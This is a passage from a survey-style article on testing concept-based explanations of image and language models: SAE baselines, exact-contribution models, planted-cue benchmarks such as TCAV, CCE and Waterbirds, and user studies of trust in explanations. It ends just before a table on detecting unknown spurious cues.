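The normal SAEs did not clearly outperform the soft-frozen ones on the usual tests, which suggests that these tests don't measure whether an SAE has found meaningful features. One type of SAE accounted for 85% of the variance in the activations when trained normally and 79% when soft-frozen. For another type, a language model used short descriptions of the features to predict when they were active, with 90% accuracy for the normal version and 88% for the soft-frozen one. In a causal test, the researchers edited features to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing another, such as its language. The soft-frozen SAEs did as well as the normal ones or slightly better.

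The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A vector can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random vectors in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is more than enough for the vector to learn a meaningful direction.

The fully frozen versions did worse, so training the dictionary does matter. They accounted for only 58% and 60% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on the causal test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs. Probing, which looks for the single feature that best predicts a property such as sentiment, failed most clearly as a test. Accuracy was 0.70 for both a normal SAE and one with a frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any property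 by chance.

A further experiment used artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and suggest that new SAE designs should have to clearly beat the frozen versions. Nobody appears to have run this comparison on DN-CBM. It would be easy to train its SAE with a frozen dictionary, name the features as usual and ask people whether the names fit less well.

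### Building a model whose contributions add up

FaCT avoids estimating importance by changing the network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues build it from B-cos layers, in which a unit with a weight vector w of length one gives the output

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

The second factor shrinks the output when the input x points in a different direction from w. With B = 2, w = (0.8, 0.6) and x = (3, 4), the dot product is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 0.96 × 4.8 = 4.608. This splits exactly into 0.96 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.304 from the first number in x and 0.96 × 0.6 × 4 = 2.304 from the second.

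Stacking such layers preserves this property, so for any given image the whole network is equivalent to one matrix multiplication, with a different matrix for every image. FaCT places an SAE between two layers and passes only the reconstructed features onward, so each class score is an exact sum of concept contributions. The SAE can be placed at an early or late layer, whereas SURF works only for the last one. Adding the SAE lowered the networks' ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points.

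Even when the contributions sum exactly to the output, removing a concept can lower the score by more or less than its contribution. In the example, setting the second number to zero lowers the cosine to 0.8 and the output to 1.92. The output falls by 2.69, not by the second number's contribution of 2.30, because the first number's contribution also shrinks. A deletion test can therefore provide information about FaCT that the sum does not.

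Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of their contributions, as measured by FaCT. This lowered the top class's score and the overall accuracy faster than following two existing ranking methods, especially in earlier layers. In one early layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts contributes to every decision. FaCT's ranking still did best when the researchers protected those concepts from deletion. Such concepts can be essential to the network but still be poor reasons for a particular prediction. To account for this, an explanation could show how far each contribution differs from its average over many images.

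FaCT's sums are exact only for FaCT itself. Anyone who wants to understand a classifier already in use would have to replace it with FaCT or rely on estimates.

### Certifying a sparse autoencoder

For an existing language model, one can at least ask how much of its behaviour survives when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn this into a mathematical guarantee. They measure loss as the average number of bits by which a model fails to predict the next token, so lower is better. Apart from terms that shrink as the amount of test data grows, their bound is

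loss of the original model ≤ loss with the SAE + reconstruction gap + Δη

The loss with the SAE is computed using only features that were active in an earlier calibration text. The reconstruction gap is the average difference in loss with and without the SAE. The last term accounts for texts that need other features; η is the share of such texts, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the result informative if the bound is lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B.

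For layer 30 of that model, the bound approaches 6.206 + 0.915 + 16.97 × 0.0029 ≈ 7.17 bits, so the SAE qualifies. For layer 16, it approaches 10.722 + 5.448 + 16.97 × 0.0518 ≈ 17.05 bits. That is above 16.97, so no amount of test data would make the SAE qualify. The same is true of layers 4, 8 and 12. This is partly because later layers amplify small errors made in early ones. SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B also qualified, and for GPT-2 the choice of layer mattered much less.

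The certificate is useful for ruling out SAEs such as the one at layer 4, where an explanation would describe a model that predicts text very differently from Llama. But qualifying means little, because equal guessing among some 128,000 tokens is a very low standard. The layer 20 SAE qualified even though the model with the SAE agreed with the original on the most likely next token only 36% of the time, compared with 67% at layer 30.

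### Wrong names leave the scores unchanged

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also shuffled their SAEs so that each activation multiplied another feature's dictionary vector. The reconstruction gap grew substantially for all three models. Shuffling only the features' names would not have changed the gap, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that their certificate does not cover what individual features mean.

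The same is true of deletion tests, SURF and FaCT's sums, none of which use the concepts' names. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues give the example of a basketball photograph that FaCT classified as volleyball. One concept that contributed to both class scores responds to people wearing shirts. When the researchers used CLIP-Dissect to name it from a list of common English words, the best of the three closest matches was "rugby". The concept's contribution is exact, but a reader who saw that name would think the network had detected signs of a third sport.

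A deletion test can take a concept's name into account if someone also adds or removes the named thing in the picture, as in the lagoon edits suggested earlier.

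## Testing explanations against known answers

Editing a canoe into the lagoon photograph is a useful test because the experimenter knows beforehand that the "canoeing" activation should rise. Researchers have built larger tests on the same principle. In some, they compare an explanation with labels of what each image shows. In others, they plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the explanation includes it.

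### Labels and planted cues

Labels can establish that a photograph contains no canoe, but they don't record what a classifier used. By planting a cue, an experimenter can learn whether the classifier used that cue, but not what else it used. Because these tests check different things, an explanation can pass one and fail the other.

Suppose someone adds a small red dot to every picture of a lake in the training set, and the classifier learns to rely only on the dot. An explanation that lists "water" and "trees" would match the labels perfectly but miss the reason for the prediction. Suppose instead that the classifier relies on water, through a feature that tracks water exactly but is named "canoeing". Switching the feature off would change the predictions as much as the explanation implies, so the explanation would pass a test of reliance. It would fail a test against the labels, because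 most pictures of water contain no canoe.

Planting a cue also doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. The network might ignore the red dot if water is easier to learn, so experimenters have to check the trained model, usually by testing it on images in which the cue is missing or misleading.

### The Jaccard index and the SUN attributes

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the concepts that a method reports for an image and the concepts in its labels:

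Jaccard = TP / (TP + FN + FP)

TP is the number of labelled concepts the method reports, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of concepts it reports without a matching label. If the labels for the lagoon were "lake", "trees", "clouds" and "reflection", and a method reported "lake", "trees" and "canoeing", the index would be 2 / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.4. A method that reported every entry on a list of 102 would catch all four labels but score only 4/102, or about 0.04.

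The scores of 18.3 for DN-CBM and 22.0 for CLIP on the SUN Attributes dataset are this index, averaged over images and multiplied by 100. To calculate DN-CBM's score, Rao and colleagues named the SAE features using the dataset's list of attributes. They merged features with the same name by taking the strongest activation, and used separate images to choose the activation above which each attribute counted as present. They applied the same procedure to CLIP's similarities. Another bottleneck model, CDM, had scored 15.7 in a similar test.

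A score of 18.3 means roughly four or five missed or false attributes for every correct one. The SAE was at a disadvantage because it wasn't trained to find these particular attributes, but the comparison provides no evidence that its features detect them better than CLIP's similarities do. The researchers also replaced the vocabulary, so the test leaves out the step that produced "clic". It measures how well the features can detect labelled attributes, but provides little information about how often the 20,000-word list misnames the features.

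### Starting from the labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) searched an SAE for the features that best predicted each concept label, ignoring any names given to the features. They allowed up to three features per concept because SAEs often split one concept across several.

The search first picks the feature that is active on the set of images closest to the labelled set. It then sets aside the labelled images that this feature covers, looks for the best match to the rest, and stops when another feature would not improve the F1 score. Suppose ten images show a boat. One feature is active on six of them and on nothing else, which gives an F1 of 0.75. A second is active on three of the other four and on one image without a boat. If activity in either feature counts as a detection, the pair detects nine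 of the ten boat images with one false alarm, and F1 rises to 0.90.

Klotz and colleagues tested four types of SAE with 128 to 4,096 features, trained on embeddings of bird photographs (CUB) and everyday scenes (COCO). Because a large SAE has more chances to match a label by luck, they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each result. On the bird photographs, every type scored well below simple classifiers trained on the labels, so the embeddings contained attribute information that the SAE features did not isolate.

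A good match can still be a coincidence of the data. A feature for open water will predict "boat" fairly well in most photo collections. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one, or a street with and without an umbrella. For each pair, they recorded whether the matched features switched on or off:

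TAPAScore = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Δ(added) is the average change in detections of the attribute the edit added, and Δ(removed) is the average change for the attribute it removed. If detections of "spotted" rise by 0.4 and detections of "plain" fall by 0.3, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. The highest possible score is 2 for swaps and 1 for removals.

Untrained SAEs and random activations scored near zero, and trained SAEs scored clearly higher. Three older measures of interpretability did not reliably separate the trained SAEs from the others, and one rated the untrained SAE above the trained ones. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the new score for matching the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the other new score, TAPAScore, peaked early and then fell sharply. Some features in the larger SAEs evidently matched the labels by responding to something that accompanied the attribute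 rather than to the attribute itself.

Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size. DN-CBM's SAE has 8,192 features, twice as many as their largest, but it was also trained on far more images, so their advice may not apply to it.

### Birds with one attribute swapped

Concept bottleneck models for the CUB bird dataset usually learn from attribute labels assigned to each species rather than to each photograph. A majority vote of annotators' answers determines each species' labels, so every blue jay photograph gets the same list of attributes. A model can learn to recognise blue jays and output the list without using the crown or the wings, and it would still look accurate on ordinary test photographs.

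*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) broke this connection with 38,400 generated pictures of familiar species, each with one unfamiliar attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. The pictures cover 33 species and 32 attributes in 768 combinations. An image model checked 500 pictures for each combination and kept the best 50, and people then reviewed a sample. For the yellow-crowned blue jay, a bottleneck model gave exactly the list of attributes it had learned for blue jays, including a blue crown.

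The table shows how often each model reported the attribute in the picture and how often it reported the one the swap had removed.

| | Reports the new attribute | Reports the removed attribute | Accuracy on the same attributes in CUB photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model, two parts trained separately | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| Bottleneck model, trained as a whole | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
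| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 0% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 79.4% |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that no model reached 50% on the new attribute, which they treat as chance. Comparing the first two columns is more informative, because a model that rarely reports any attribute, like the one with separate networks, will miss the new attribute and avoid the removed one for the same reason. Both standard bottleneck models reported the removed attribute more often than the new one. The concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, responded to the picture but missed more than half of the new attributes.

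CLIP had an easier task, since it only had to choose the best match within a group of attributes, such as the possible crown colours. One of the larger versions chose the visible attribute 45.5% of the time and the removed one 26.8%, where guessing would give about 9% for each. People chose correctly 92.4% of the time. CLIP's answer therefore depends partly on the visible crown, but the species still biases it toward the usual colour, the same kind of error as a high score for "surfboard" on an empty sea.

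Some of the drop may come from using generated pictures, but probably not most of it, because a separate bird classifier had recognised all 33 species perfectly in generated pictures without a swap.

### Writing the answer on the picture

The best-known test with a planted cue is the caption experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV. The researchers collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote the class name at the bottom of each. They trained four networks on versions of the data with different amounts of caption noise. With no noise, every cab had the caption "cab". At a noise level of 0.3, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the right caption in 30% of the pictures.

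A network could learn from the object, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had used the object. All four networks stayed accurate on cabs. On cucumbers, networks trained with noisier captions were more accurate without captions, which makes sense because an unreliable caption is less useful to learn.

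Yeh and colleagues define a concept's TCAV score as the share of a class's training images whose class score would rise after a tiny step in the concept's direction. These scores followed the accuracies closely. The object concept scored high for cabs in every network, and its score for cucumbers rose with the noise.

The paper calls accuracy on pictures without captions an approximate ground truth, but the approximation can fail. Suppose a network adds 2 points to a class for the right object and 3 points for the right caption. Without a caption, a picture of a cab gets 2 points for "cab" and none for the other classes, so the network is always right and appears to rely on the object. Yet when the pictures have captions, the caption contributes more. A picture of a cab captioned "zebra" would reveal this, because "zebra" would win by 3 points to 2.

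*Visual-TCAV* (2024) repeated the experiment with wrong labels of this kind. Its training images had coloured squares containing a letter, such as a purple "Z" on zebras, and the test used 200 wrongly tagged images per class. High accuracy on these test images meant that the model relied more on the object than on the tag. The method's attributions generally agreed with this stricter standard. For example, the attribution to the "C" tag for cucumbers fell as accuracy on the wrongly tagged images rose.

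Both experiments compare a few concepts that the researchers chose because they were relevant. Neither includes unrelated words that could rank first, so the experiments can't show how a method would behave with 20,000 candidates.

### Twenty planted correlations

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran a test with many more possible wrong answers. They trained 20 image classifiers to tell apart cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each training set, one animal appeared only with a particular concept. In one set, every dog was in snow, and the classifier tended to misclassify dogs without snow. The researchers used 50 pictures of this kind for each classifier.

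Their method, CCE, explains a mistake by finding which concepts would correct it. It has a direction cⱼ for each of 168 concepts and looks for weights w that make the following small:

loss(right class, embedding + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) + penalty on the weights

The penalty keeps the number of concepts low. CCE also never adds a concept that the picture already contains, or more of a concept than any training picture had. If the weight for "snow" is the largest, adding snow to the embedding contributes most to changing the prediction back to "dog".

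Abid and colleagues counted how often the planted companion was among the top three concepts. They call this precision, but because each picture has only one right answer, it is the success rate.

| Method | Planted concept in the top three | Typical rank |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 95% | 1.85 |
| CCE, testing one concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% | 4.63 |
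| CCE on a control model with nothing planted | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |
| Conceptual sensitivity score (from TCAV) | 0.3% | 76.5 |

The control is the most valuable row because it used the same pictures and list of concepts and changed only the classifier. If CCE had named "snow" just because snow is associated with dogs, it would have named it for the control model too. The sensitivity score's poor result is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because its designers meant it for whole classes, not single pictures.

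"Snow" is also a top-ranked concept with no link to the input, since none of these photographs contains snow. It is still the right answer, because CCE ranks concepts by what adding them would change. A reader who mistook the list for a description of the photograph would call "snow" a false detection. Printing "more snow" instead would prevent this misunderstanding.

### Switching off the background in Waterbirds

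The DN-CBM paper includes a test with a planted cue, the Waterbirds experiment, in which the background perfectly predicted the class during training. Rao and colleagues sorted the classifier's ten concepts by hand into five bird concepts and five others, including "canoeing" and "clic". The results for each group of test images are more informative than the overall accuracy.

| Test images | All ten concepts | Bird concepts only | Other concepts only |
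|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| All images | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |

The first column confirms that the classifier learned the planted cue, since it did far worse when bird and background disagreed. The last column is the strongest evidence about the names. Accuracy there was below 30% on the mismatched images, but would have been near 50% if the five other concepts were uninformative. On the matching images it stayed at 85.8% or more. The classifier was now mostly classifying images by their background, so these five features together do respond to the scenery.

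Using only the names, a person could separate bird features from background features well enough to improve the classifier by 6.6 points, which a list of random words could not have allowed. But the sorting needed only a coarse distinction. A person would have put "canoeing" in the right group whether its feature responds to canoes, lakes or wet grass. The experiment also doesn't show that all ten names were sorted correctly, because four correctly sorted background features could hide the effect of one misplaced bird feature. Even with only bird concepts, accuracy for waterbirds on land was just 71.3%, so some features with bird names may also respond to the surroundings.

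A stricter version would measure the accuracy on mismatched images for all 252 ways to keep five features out of ten, which would take very little computing. If the hand-sorted set ranked at or near the top, choosing features by name would have worked almost as well as choosing them using the labels. Swapping "clic" with each bird concept in turn would show whether "clic" belongs with the birds.

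### Known reasons in language models

An experimenter can't easily change one attribute of a text without changing others. Changing an applicant's education in a CV, for example, may also require changing the jobs that follow from it. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) address this by first specifying which concepts causally influence which others in each of three tasks (predicting violence against nurses, detecting a disease and screening CVs). They then had GPT-4o write texts from the resulting values. To change a concept, they recalculated everything that depends on it and regenerated the text with the same fictional author and outline.

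The known answer is the difference between the model's predictions for the two texts:

effect = f(changed text) − f(original text)

Here f gives the probability of each possible answer. Measuring the effect in the model avoids assuming that the model learned what the data contained. In the violence data, for example, changing a nurse's age had a true effect of 1.15 on the outcome (in summed changes of probability). In the three models trained on these data, the effect of age was 1.05, 0.76 and 0.51. An explanation that gave age the importance it had in the data would have overstated its importance in two of the models.

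Toker and colleagues scored explanations of single texts by how often they correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect. The best method was right 74% of the time on average. It finds an existing text that has the changed value but otherwise resembles the original, and compares the model's predictions for the two. Having a language model rewrite the text had worked best on an earlier benchmark of short restaurant reviews, but here it scored 49%, about the same as guessing. Toker and colleagues also compared the three most important concepts for a whole task. The best method found all three for one disease model, although in a different order, and missed one for each of the two other models shown.

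In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), experimenters planted reasons directly by fine-tuning GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices according to set numerical weights, such as giving one attribute of a flat twice as much weight as another. The weights the models then used correlated with the targets at 0.84 and 0.87. When asked to report their weights, the models gave answers that correlated with the ones they used. The original models' answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Like the control in the snow experiment, this comparison shows that the fine-tuned models were not just guessing what anyone would find important.

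Most stated reasons have no planted answer, but some imply a testable prediction. If a model calls a film review negative and says that replacing "dull" with "gripping" would change its verdict, one can make the edit and run the model again. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that models usually produced edits that changed the answer but were much larger than necessary. A complete rewrite of the review would also pass this test, but one would learn nothing from it about the reason for the verdict. When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models typically changed too little to alter the answer.

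*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models from two older families and reports that the larger ones do better at this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also has encouraging results, from a different test in which a second model predicts the first one's answers to related questions. Seeing the first model's explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

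Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside the model instead. They had five language models answer questions once directly and once after written reasoning, and used an SAE to find the features that were active at the answer in both cases. Then they removed these shared features from the direct run and measured the loss of confidence:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

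Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. This held when the researchers matched the sizes of the two edits. However, the amount of overlap was a poor guide to its importance. Cases with above-average overlap had an above-average Δp 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some features that mattered had no counterpart in the written reasoning. So even when the reasoning shares most of its features with the direct answer, a reader may not learn which of those features produced the answer.

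### How far the tests carry over

Planted cues tend to be simpler than natural ones. A caption or a coloured square is easy to see, is nearly always in the same place and often predicts the class perfectly. The experimenter also knows what to look for, which makes a large difference. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues and judged explanations from the position of a user who didn't know about them. The methods they tested, including concept-based ones, were ineffective, especially for hard-to-see cues such as a blurred background. Heat-map methods also raised false alarms about models that did not use the cue.

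There is some evidence from faults that nobody had planted. Abid and colleagues applied CCE to a chest X-ray classifier trained only on frontal views. For each of 150 misclassified side views, CCE ranked "lateral view" as the concept whose removal would have helped most. But the researchers suspected this fault and had put "lateral view" on the list of concepts, so the objection about unknown cues still applies.

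Natural images also make it harder to tell which cue caused a failure. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi examined a benchmark in which CLIP gets 32.1% of animals wrong in the "easy" photographs and 46.6% in the "hard" ones, supposedly because the hard ones have unusual backgrounds. They attribute only about 6% of the errors in the easy photographs and 7% in the hard ones to the background. Most of the errors were confusions between similar species. These shares are estimates because they depend on the researchers' own explanation method, which hides groups of image patches from CLIP and records the change in its score. Backgrounds can still matter a great deal. When the researchers placed the same objects in 20 different settings, accuracy fell by 24 points on average, with drops of more than 50 points for some classes and hardly any for others.

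Labels have the opposite weakness. They describe natural images, but people disagree about them and leave things out. For the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual CUB labels, only 57.5% of the labels on individual photographs agreed with the label for the species. Even a method that described every bird perfectly would lose points wherever the labels are wrong. Label errors affect absolute scores such as 18.3 more than comparisons between methods, since errors in the SUN labels also lowered CLIP's score. *CBX-Bench* (2026) avoids concept labels by having people choose the better of two explanations for the same image. Their choices can be used to compare methods with different vocabularies, but they measure plausibility.

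A model may also use something that isn't on any list. Abid and colleagues deleted the planted concept from CCE's list before running it, and the method then named concepts that resemble the missing one or often occur with it. They regard these as useful hints, which they would be for a user who already suspects snow. Other users would see an ordinary word with a high score and no sign that the right one was unavailable. DN-CBM similarly named its bridge features "prague" and "lisbon".

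The two kinds of test can be combined to check a single doubtful concept. To examine "canoeing", one could edit a canoe into every natural lake in the training images, leave the lagoons as they are, and retrain only DN-CBM's last layer. Testing the new classifier on lagoons with canoes would show whether it had learned to use the canoe as a cue. If it had, "canoeing" should contribute much more to "natural lake" than it did in the original classifier, and erasing the canoe should remove that contribution. If the contribution stayed high without the canoe, the feature would be responding to the lake and its name would be wrong, even though the classifier was using the canoe through other terms in its sum.

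## What unrelated top concepts do to users' trust

Most people test an explanation by comparing a word such as "canoeing" with the photograph, rather than by retraining a classifier. They then decide whether to believe the explanation, and often the prediction too.

### Can users ignore the absurd ones?

Abid and colleagues think practitioners can easily discard unrelated concepts when more relevant ones with larger scores appear beside them. When they applied CCE, their method for explaining mistakes, to a classifier of 114 skin conditions, it sometimes gave "water" or "ashcan" as a reason. They suspect that their list of concepts had no name for certain skin textures, and that the directions for these two words happened to resemble those textures. They think practitioners can extend the list once it is clear what is missing. These are predictions about users, since they left user studies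 to future work.

The argument works best when the unrelated concept is low on the list. When it ranks first, no concept more relevant to the input has a larger score.

Abid and colleagues' experiments also show that users who dismiss a seemingly unrelated concept could miss a real problem with the classifier. In one training set, every bear appeared with a chair. CCE then put "chair" among its top three concepts for 94% of the misclassified bears. A reader might reasonably discard the word because chairs have nothing to do with bears, but the classifier got 82% of bears with chairs right and only 44% of bears without them. In the skin experiment, CCE listed dark skin as a main obstacle for 23 of 24 misclassified dark-skin images of one condition, allergic contact dermatitis. A doctor expecting symptoms might discard that too, although only 24 of the 420 training images of the condition showed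 dark skin.

Discarding implausible concepts also leaves plausible errors in place. When the researchers deleted "snow" from the list for the classifier that had seen dogs only in snow, the top concept became "mountain", which looks like a reasonable cue for an outdoor photograph. When they deleted "chair" for the bears, the top five were "food", "candlestick", "plate", "lamp" and "fabric". These are absurd for a bear, but they point to the inside of a house, where most chairs are. A user who judged by plausibility would keep "mountain" and discard the household concepts, which are the better clue.

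Some illustrative numbers show the trade-off. Suppose a method produces 100 top concepts, and "correct" means that the concept names something the model used.

| | Looks sensible | Looks odd |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong | 10 | 10 |

Odd concepts are wrong half the time here, compared with an eighth of the time for sensible ones, so users have good reason to check the odd ones. Discarding every odd concept would lower the error rate from 20% to 12.5%, but it would also delete ten correct reports, the ones from which users would have learned something new.

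An absurd concept name should also lower users' confidence in the other names in the explanation. DN-CBM names every feature by the same nearest-word rule, so if some names are visibly wrong, some plausible names are probably wrong too.

### Explaining the oddity away

Users may try to make sense of an unrelated concept instead of dismissing it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation. Most tried to reconcile the explanation with the decision rather than doubt the decision. Rao and colleagues may have done the same when they attributed "toaster" to the corroded surface in a junkyard photograph.

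Noticing an error in an explanation can keep people from relying too much on a model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including the wrong ones, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce this overreliance. An unrelated concept, such as "canoeing" for a photograph without a canoe, might have a similar effect.

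### Liking an explanation

Preference is the easiest thing to measure in a user study. In the SpLiCE user study, Bhalla and colleagues asked participants to rate concepts for relevance to the image, relevance to the prediction, and informativeness. SpLiCE was rated significantly higher than both competing methods, including for informativeness.

People can judge whether a concept is relevant to an image by looking, so the study is fair evidence that SpLiCE's lists usually describe the picture. Participants could not judge relevance to the prediction this way, because they had no way to know what the model had used. They also saw only correct predictions, so the study could not show whether the lists would help anyone notice a mistake.

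In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of language model answers based on retrieved documents, many participants preferred the objectively lower-quality answer when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable.

### Predicting what the model will do

A harder test is whether people draw correct conclusions about the model, as in the 50-person experiment with captioned pictures. In each of six tasks, participants saw four pictures with heat maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. Their ratings were close to chance, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Yeh and colleagues report a near-perfect result with concept scores, but that result is not in the original account, which gives human results only for heat maps. The experiment is therefore good evidence against heat maps, but it doesn't show that concept names work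 any better.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested concept explanations on 125 participants recruited online, giving each ten photographs. Most participants saw a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were in the picture. The interface turned their marks into scores for four possible classes, and the class with the highest score counted as the prediction of the model's answer. A comparison group got no concepts, only ten example images for each class.

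| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of present concepts that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct predictions of the model's class | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the labelled concepts gave the model's class, so anyone who agreed with every label would have scored 100%. Participants lost a third of the score entirely because they disagreed with the labels about what was in the picture. People decide that a concept is unrelated by looking for it, so they can wrongly judge a concept unrelated when they overlook it, and these participants overlooked more than a quarter of the concepts that were there. The small lead over example images could easily be chance, since individual scores varied widely.

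When asked to choose between explanations of different lengths, 82% of participants picked 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% picked 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32. The reasons for this limit are preference, time and recognition, since prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. Short lists can also mislead. In the lagoon example, leaving out "beach" made an uncertain prediction look certain.

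### Letting a language model stand in for the user

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, replaced the participants with language models. They call the measure simulatability, which is the share of new inputs for which the simulator correctly predicts another model's output:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
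2. It sees examples with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each one.
3. It predicts the classifier's output for new texts without any explanation of those texts, since an explanation could reveal the answer.

The classifiers sorted texts such as short biographies and film reviews. Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator and ran 24,560 combinations of settings for about $7. They ranked the concept-extraction methods by how often each beat the others under the same conditions. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first, and sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. PCA and SVD ranked below giving no explanation.

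The explanations made no measurable difference when the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, could see the real class names. It could do the task itself, so it apparently ignored the concepts. The explanations helped only when the researchers replaced names such as "Surgeon" with "Class_0". The same problem affects studies with people, because anyone who sees a photograph of a lake can guess that the classifier will answer "lake", whatever concepts the explanation lists.

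Poché and colleagues also compared two ways of presenting a concept, either as a list of the words that activated it most strongly or as a label written by a more capable language model. The word lists ranked higher with all three simulators they tried. This supports showing users what activates a feature, even if a list is less neat than a single name.

They acknowledge that they have no proof that people would rank the methods the same way. The simulators are also old. A newer model might use the concepts better, or it might be so good at the original task that it would need them even less.

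### Wrong explanations and misplaced trust

Someone can predict a model's answers well and still trust the wrong ones. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured trust by asking people to answer first and then showing them an AI's suggestion. Switching from a wrong answer to a correct suggestion counted as warranted trust, and switching to an incorrect suggestion counted as overtrust. With text explanations, participants who had experience with AI switched in 51.1% of cases where trust was warranted and 36.9% of cases where the suggestion was incorrect. The 14-point difference reflects how well they distinguished correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Participants without such experience followed 73.3% of the incorrect suggestions.

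A study can measure the effect on users' trust only if it includes enough wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each participant judged an AI's answers to eight science and mathematics problems. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants lost $0.25 for each incorrect judgment. A participant who accepted or rejected every answer would be right half the time.

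*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also reports correct and wrong advice separately. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to agree with the advice, but there was no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

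*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews two experiments in which researchers deliberately gave people incorrect explanations. In one, the explanations made people worse at classifying birds with an AI's help, especially if they were not experts. In the other, which used architectural styles, people also did worse afterwards on their own. An unrelated concept could therefore harm a user's judgment in later cases too, if the user learns from it what to look for.

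The closest match to showing users an unrelated concept is showing them an explanation from a different case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested such explanations in a task that involved judging the size of a model's error. All conditions included the same data and importance scores, and two also included a written explanation.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
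| Explanation of this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Confidence rose with the real explanations and nearly as much with the mismatched ones, though the second increase narrowly missed statistical significance. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations that contained no information also increased people's agreement with a classifier and could cause misplaced trust.

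Most of these explanations were sentences. An odd word in a ranked list is easier to spot than a fluent paragraph about the wrong case, but a wrong word that is plausible, such as "mountain", probably has much the same effect as the paragraph.

### Cues that nobody told the user about

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues is the best-known test of whether explanations help people notice an unexpected fault. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some classifiers were sound and others relied on a planted cue. The researchers told only one group that such cues were possible. The table gives the median recommendations, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

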